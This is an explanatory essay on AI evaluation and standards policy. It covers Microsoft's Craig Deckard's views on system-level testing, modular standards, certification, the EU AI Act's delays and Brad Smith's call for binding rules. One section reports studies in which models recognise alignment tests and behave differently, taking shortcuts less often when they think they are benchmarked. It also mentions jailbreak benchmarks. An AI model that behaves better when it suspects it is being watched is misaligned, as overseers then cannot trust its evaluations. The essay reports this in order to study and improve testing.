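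The workshop had produced similar evidence. When Microsoft asked the experts how their fields defined risk and where they set limits, those from fields such as aviation and nuclear power answered quickly. Those from nanoscience and genome editing said it depended on the use. Craig Deckard calls these last two "horizontal" technologies because many industries use them, and she thinks AI resembles them.

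She therefore wants more system-level evaluation, which tests the product or setting in which people use a model, alongside evaluation of the model by itself. Most attention had gone to models, and she said that good practice for testing whole systems was even less developed. The bank in the earlier example would have to test its mortgage system on its own applicants, with its own loan officers reviewing refusals. This is sensible, but it moves part of the work from the model's developer to the developer's customers. Whether that is fair depends on how much the developer tells them, and Craig Deckard said she wanted to study what information each company in the AI value chain should pass on.

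Testing in context also limits where a result applies, as the bank's fairness test in Ohio and France showed. Countries can still share the method, and this is mostly what she means by standardisation.

### Rigour, standardisation and interpretability

Craig Deckard thinks AI testing has to become more rigorous, standardised and interpretable. Rigour means defining a risk precisely and measuring it in a scientifically valid way. In its fairness test, the bank would have to decide whether "unfair" meant refusing one group more often overall, or more often among people who would have repaid the loan, because the two measures can give opposite answers. Standardisation means having an accepted, valid method for running the test and recording the results, so that two competent testers don't get different answers merely because they worked differently. Interpretability means that people who receive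 the result can tell how much weight to give it and where it stops applying. A manager at the bank, for example, should be able to see whether a two-point gap in refusals is a reason to delay the launch. (AI researchers usually use "interpretability" to mean the study of a model's inner workings, which is a different subject.)

The podcast's host, Kathleen Sullivan, asked what could multiply the world's testing capacity tenfold. Craig Deckard said standardisation would help most, though it was not the only thing that mattered. Organisations will have to run tests in a vast number of settings. Most cannot invent a test, but with a common method they could use one that others had developed. Experts on medical devices and cybersecurity had told Microsoft that small businesses could not put the same resources into testing as large ones. Standard methods would let small businesses manage their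 own risks more cheaply and fit into larger companies' supply chains.

The first Hiroshima reports support part of this. Bogen and colleagues found that small firms and service providers often lacked the staff to answer the questions, and that firms in a narrow part of the market could see little of what their suppliers had done. A standard test record from the supplier would have helped. The reports don't show that standardisation would do more than better measurement, and Craig Deckard offered no figures for this. Her definition requires a standard method to be scientifically valid, so rigour has to come first. Otherwise thousands of small firms will adopt the same faulty test, and the fault will be harder to notice because their results agree.

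As a practical example, she cited Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which had recently published its findings. The pilot paired companies using AI applications with specialist testers to look for consequences in actual use. She saw it as complementing the work of government AI institutes, which focus more on models. The pairing makes sense because the company knows its customers and the tester knows how to measure things. She did not say which faults the testers found or what the work cost. A small firm may not be able to hire a specialist for every application, so the pilot would help such firms mainly if the testers' methods could be reused.

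### The risk of standardising too soon

Microsoft's own study contains one of the better arguments against moving quickly. Experts from all eight fields agreed that early decisions about testing matter because they are hard to scale back or undo. The cybersecurity expert Stewart Baker said that these decisions often carry the "DNA" of the moment in which they were made. Craig Deckard repeated the point on the podcast, and her example of medicines shows how this can happen. The emphasis on trials before sale shaped companies' incentives and regulators' budgets, which then made testing after sale harder.

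AI standards could become hard to change in the same way. If several governments require a particular test of today's chatbots, companies will train staff to run it, auditors will sell certificates based on it, and lawyers will cite a good score as proof of reasonable care. All of them will then have a reason to keep the test even after researchers find a better one.

Craig Deckard proposes a flexible framework that earns trust while the science and the standards develop together. She distinguishes "small s" standards, which companies agree among themselves, from "big S" international standards, and suggests using the first to speed up the second. For example, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) wrote an industry specification for recording where digital content came from, then took it towards an international standard. This approach lowers the risk, since companies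 can revise an industry specification faster than countries can revise an international standard. But C2PA had an easier task, because software can check whether a photograph carries a valid digital signature, and there is no comparable check for whether a model is safe.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has chosen a similar order. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it proposed working with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it was not trying to impose requirements.

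### When a model suspects a test

The science has also become harder since Craig Deckard recorded the podcast. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by giving it a chance to break a rule unnoticed. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

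A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. The test result depends on evaluation invariance, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, defines as how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's audit suggests that Mythos 5.2 is not fully invariant. In 43 per cent of transcripts, reviewers found evidence from inside the model that linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. As cheema complains, Anthropic reported little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

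Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that the effect can go either way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

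In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six responded less appropriately to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially. Giving it a false description of what was measured moved the results in the opposite direction. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added sentence mentioned agent behaviour as well as the benchmark.

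So a test score may make a model look better or worse than it is, and the size of the error can differ between models. This is a serious problem for a standard test because its purpose is to make models comparable. If one model correctly guesses what the test measures and another guesses wrong, their scores are not comparable, even if the questions and conditions are the same. Standardisation may also make guessing easier. A fixed, published test lets every country measure models in the same way, but developers' training data will probably come to include descriptions of it. Governments that accept one another's results would then share the error as well as the savings. The problem is not confined to American companies. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American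 level within a few months.

The finding is a problem for tests of advanced general-purpose models, especially tests of how they behave when they could do something wrong. It doesn't affect tests of a simple scoring program, such as one a bank might use for mortgages. That kind of program can't detect that it is being tested, so its error rate on past applications is as informative as it was before.

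For those models, standards bodies could standardise the checks on a test before the test itself. They could require developers to report how often a model detected signs that it was being tested, to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, and to vary the questions or keep some of them secret. Government institutes could hold the secret questions, and Microsoft signed testing agreements with governments in 2026, but a small firm can't use a test that it isn't allowed to see.

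## 2026: A modular system of standards and the question of who writes it

On 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Craig Deckard described the system of standards she hoped to see in two years. She was on a panel with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Qualcomm, a Singaporean official and a representative of India's national standards body. The other two panellists were the heads of MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. The automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) garbles some names and numbers, so it is more reliable for the speakers' meaning than for their exact words.

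### Between principles and tests

Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, applies to its product groups, engineers and sales staff. Craig Deckard said it gives them a common idea of "what good looks like", and that outside standards should do the same for companies, their customers and governments. She said people in AI governance tend to get stuck either on broad norms, such as evaluating risk and being transparent, or in technical detail. Technical standards would fill the gap by setting out what companies should do in practice.

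The comparison makes the job sound easier than it is. If Microsoft's engineers and sales staff disagree about the rulebook, a senior manager can decide. Nobody has that authority over Microsoft, Google and the Indian government, so an international standard may contain only what they can all accept.

She said that model developers, application developers and deployers each control part of the risk in the AI value chain, and that many deployers already follow standards and laws for their own sector. But nobody has worked out in detail how these duties fit together. Esther Tetruashvily, OpenAI's AI standards lead, described the same problem from a seller's perspective. OpenAI and its customers each have their own risk controls but no common language for matching them, and it can be unclear who is best placed to control a particular risk.

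Earlier that day, in a session covered by Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026), Craig Deckard drew on her years in cybersecurity, where she said people had spent decades emphasising one part of the supply chain or another instead of dealing with all of it at once. She thought AI would be harder because cybersecurity at least has a single kind of harm to prevent. She also favoured provenance tools, which track the changing components in an AI system. A hospital would need something like this to know that a supplier had replaced the model inside a product and that the old test results might no longer apply.

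### How a modular system might work

Her main proposal, made at the end of the standards panel, was that standards for general-purpose technology, particular sectors and particular uses should fit together, so that progress on one could help with the others. Standards bodies could then revise the parts as the science improved, without starting from scratch.

She gave no worked example, but suppose a hospital and a bank use the same language model to summarise documents. A laboratory runs a general test and finds that 2 per cent of the model's summaries contain a claim the source doesn't support. Both organisations can use that result. The hospital then checks whether the model leaves out allergies or misreads its doctors' abbreviations, while the bank checks whether it misstates applicants' debts. If researchers later replace the general test with a better one, the hospital can keep its allergy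 check.

The same result could still lead to different decisions. Rebecca Weiss, who runs MLCommons, said a benchmark should estimate how likely a risky behaviour is under stated conditions and leave users to decide whether that risk is acceptable. If the hospital produces 500 summaries a day, it should expect about ten with an unsupported claim, any of which could affect a patient's treatment. The bank might accept the same rate if an employee compares every summary with the original application.

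Reusing a test also saves work only if the result holds in the new setting, and language is one reason it might not. A model that resists misuse in English may be easier to jailbreak in Tamil, according to remarks in her third session that day. (The transcript in Digital Watch's *Welfare for All Ensuring Equitable AI in the Worlds Democracies* (2026) attributes them to another speaker, but the accompanying summary credits her.) Microsoft and others had therefore extended an MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which had been largely in English, to several Indian and other Asian languages. A hospital in Chennai would need both the Tamil and English results, and somebody would have to check that neither was missing.

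Parts that pass their own tests can also fail when combined. The model may summarise accurately and the hospital's records system may work as designed, but if the records system sends the model last year's notes, the summary will be wrong. Only a test of the whole system would catch that. In 2025, Craig Deckard called for more such tests, which are the hardest to reuse elsewhere.

Microsoft has since made its own rulebook modular. Its *Responsible AI in 2026*, published in September 2026, describes core requirements that always apply and others that apply only in particular situations, such as when a system has strong hacking abilities. The company organised the rules by whether they concern models, platform services or applications, and by whether it develops or deploys them. This is some evidence that the design is practical, although Microsoft controls the whole rulebook and doesn't have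 to persuade a separate committee to change any part of it.

Craig Deckard also said that people had been calling AI evaluation "nascent" for years without any common way to judge whether it still was. She thought that judgment could be standardised too, so that people would know how far to rely on tests when deciding whether to deploy a system. She didn't say what the measure would be. It might be how often two laboratories get the same result from the same test, or how well scores predict failures after release. Either would be valuable, because a poor test could then be discredited even if many companies had paid to adopt it.

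### Why AI companies get certified

The other panellists, but not Craig Deckard, discussed ISO/IEC 42001, the existing standard for AI management systems. Tetruashvily said that OpenAI had just obtained certification. She valued it as a signal to customers, who want to know that a supplier follows recognised practice and that using its product won't get them into trouble.

Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI governance for Singapore's government, pointed out that nobody had required OpenAI to get certified, and that Anthropic had a certificate too. She thought companies wanted to set themselves apart from competitors, and that smaller application developers could do the same. A certificate does this best while few companies have one. Microsoft holds certificates for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, and a buyer choosing between OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft learns little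 from a certificate that all three have. Certification may then matter most to small firms that lack it, because large customers could start to require it.

One speaker, apparently Weiss, expected certificates that represent "truces" to become more common within two years. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, these would reflect temporary agreements within an industry about what is good enough.

### Tests that go out of date

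Standards bodies work slowly compared with AI developers. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, humans could solve every environment in it and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If a committee had started work in March on a standard based on this test, it would still have had most of the drafting to do in November.

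ARC Prize verified the 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 per cent, according to the same results. If a regulator had set a threshold of 80 per cent, the model would have been above it on one setup and below it on the other. The case supports Craig Deckard's call for common methods and shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. However, this test measures ability, and safety tests may not go out of date in the same way.

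Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, addressed the problem of pace by distinguishing process standards, which describe the steps of identifying, evaluating and reducing a risk, from standards for particular tests. Process standards should last because the steps depend little on what a model can do, while the tests will need regular replacement. His example was ISO/IEC 42001, which he thought remained useful even though the AI it covers had changed.

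This is a good reason to write the process standard first, and it fits with a modular system. But the parts that last are also the least informative about a model. A company could follow every step of a process standard while using a test that its models outgrew a year ago. If a formal committee takes three years to decide when a test is obsolete and what should replace it, whoever maintains the tests will in practice make that decision. MLCommons, whose members include Microsoft, Google and Qualcomm, is a likely candidate.

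Lee said Singapore was leading work on methods for benchmarking and red teaming. She hoped ISO would accept them within a year, but said experience suggested it would take a while. In the session on AI in democracies, Lee Tiedrich, an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, described a NIST project to prepare a "zero draft" with comments from interested groups before ISO's process begins. This could shorten the early stages, but countries would still have to negotiate and vote on the text.

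### Who writes the standards

The first questioner from the audience asked how the public could know that an industry-led programme would do more than cheaply satisfy the industry, and how governments would audit it when they lacked the technical skills.

Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind replied to the first part, saying that companies want to use standards as evidence that they comply with the law, and that regulators won't accept a standard that is too abstract or reflects the lowest common denominator. Meserole had argued earlier that formal standards bodies are open, which gives them a legitimacy that industry or government often lacks when acting alone. Weiss had said that industry should not decide alone what is good enough. Nobody answered the question about auditing, and Craig Deckard did not respond to either part.

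Barnhart's safeguard works where a regulator checks the standard and can reject it. The European Commission can do this because it assesses a European standard before citing it in the Official Journal. A country with no AI law, where buyers ask only for a certificate, has no equivalent check.

Meserole is right that the committees are formally open, but taking part takes time and money. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. It found that 55 per cent of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. These figures don't measure each group's influence, and national standards bodies cast the formal votes. Companies also have knowledge of their systems that a committee needs. Still, people who draft a text have many chances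 to shape it before anyone votes.

ISO's AI committee has a similar structure. Its members are national bodies with one vote each, but those bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards, and the experts' employers often pay for their time. Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm acknowledged on the panel that many new companies can't spare anyone for this work. He thought they would still benefit from a finished standard, because they could follow it without inventing their own risk management system. They probably would benefit if the larger companies that wrote the standard kept compliance affordable for them.

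Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said that standards bodies agree more easily on technical matters than on social policy, and that AI governance involves a lot of social policy. People disagree about whether some things should be measured at all. He asked whether the panel expected a minimum that most groups could accept, or saw a way to include issues that some consider essential and others want to leave out.

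He did not get a direct answer either. A modular system could offer one, with a shared core and extra modules for countries that want them. Kshitij Bathla of the Bureau of Indian Standards had described something close to this, saying that most of India's standards work follows global standards, with added guidance for risks and uses specific to India. In the earlier session on trust, Denise Wong, a Singaporean data protection official, said that the same thing might be harmful in one country and not in another.

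A modular system risks leaving a contested issue in an optional module that few companies use. Suppose the core standard requires a bank to test its mortgage system for accuracy, while an optional module covers discrimination. The bank could truthfully advertise that it met the international standard without comparing refusal rates between groups. Countries that cared about discrimination would have to require the extra module by law, and companies would again face different rules in different countries. That may be a reasonable result, but it would reduce the savings that Craig Deckard hopes for.

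### Laws that cite unwritten standards

Barnhart said that some lawmakers had already referred to standards that did not exist. Google DeepMind had not invested heavily in standards before, but they were now an urgent priority because it needed them in order to comply. Meserole gave the example of American states that require developers of the most advanced models to have a safety framework but leave its contents largely to the standards process.

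The EU is the clearest case. The Commission asked European standards bodies to finish the AI Act's harmonised standards by April 2025. No draft reached public consultation until that October, when the one on quality management did. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without the standards that were meant to show them how.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay those duties until the standards and other guidance were ready, with final deadlines that would apply even if they weren't. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states instead agreed on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Fixed dates are the better choice because, if the law had waited for the standards, companies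 on the drafting committee could have postponed their own obligations by working slowly. Even so, people unfairly denied a mortgage by a bank's software will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

Tiedrich would avoid this problem by developing ways to evaluate AI first and deciding later whether to regulate. That reduces the risk of a badly designed law but could mean a long wait, since Craig Deckard says evaluation is still unsettled. Singapore has chosen a middle course, which Wong described in the Digital Watch transcript, and none of its measures has to wait for an international standard. It passes narrow laws against clear harms, such as AI-generated fakes of election candidates, and relies on existing sector rules and voluntary frameworks for much of the rest. For online harms, it also uses codes of practice under a broader law, because officials can update a code more easily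 than a statute.

When asked in that session whether AI needed more regulation, Craig Deckard said governments could apply existing rules or add new ones to complement them. She also said people needed to trust that governance would keep changing with the technology.

### Microsoft asks for binding rules

Microsoft's leaders took a firmer position as the year went on. Two days before the standards panel, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same summit that AI companies didn't need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). By July he was complaining that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*).

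In October, he asked for binding rules. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, reports three proposals from his interview with the BBC:

- an emergency brake for AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure
- a legal duty to report incidents, including telling victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems
- government evaluators signing off the most advanced models before release

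Smith called voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough. Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, notes that technology leaders had recently signed one at a summit hosted by President Trump, and that it carried no penalties. Smith's emphasis had changed greatly since February, but he did not strictly contradict himself, because his earlier remark concerned different risks. In the meantime, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, according to the AFP report in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the details, because it sells cloud services and Smith wants emergency brakes in cloud infrastructure as well as at the companies running the models.

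Some preparation for government sign-off had already begun. In May, Microsoft agreed to let two government bodies, the UK's AISI and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US, test its models. The American work includes looking for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model, and developing shared datasets and procedures that other testers can repeat, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. This partly answers the audience member in New Delhi who doubted that governments had the skills to audit AI companies, at least for Britain and the United States, though most countries have no comparable institute.

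Government sign-off would also require a pass mark, which the standards discussed in New Delhi do not provide. An evaluator who can block a release has to be able to defend that mark when a company objects. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass mark for models, and users of Weiss's benchmarks choose their own. Until standards bodies or legislators agree on one, each government's evaluators would have to set their own, and the same model could pass in London but fail in Washington.
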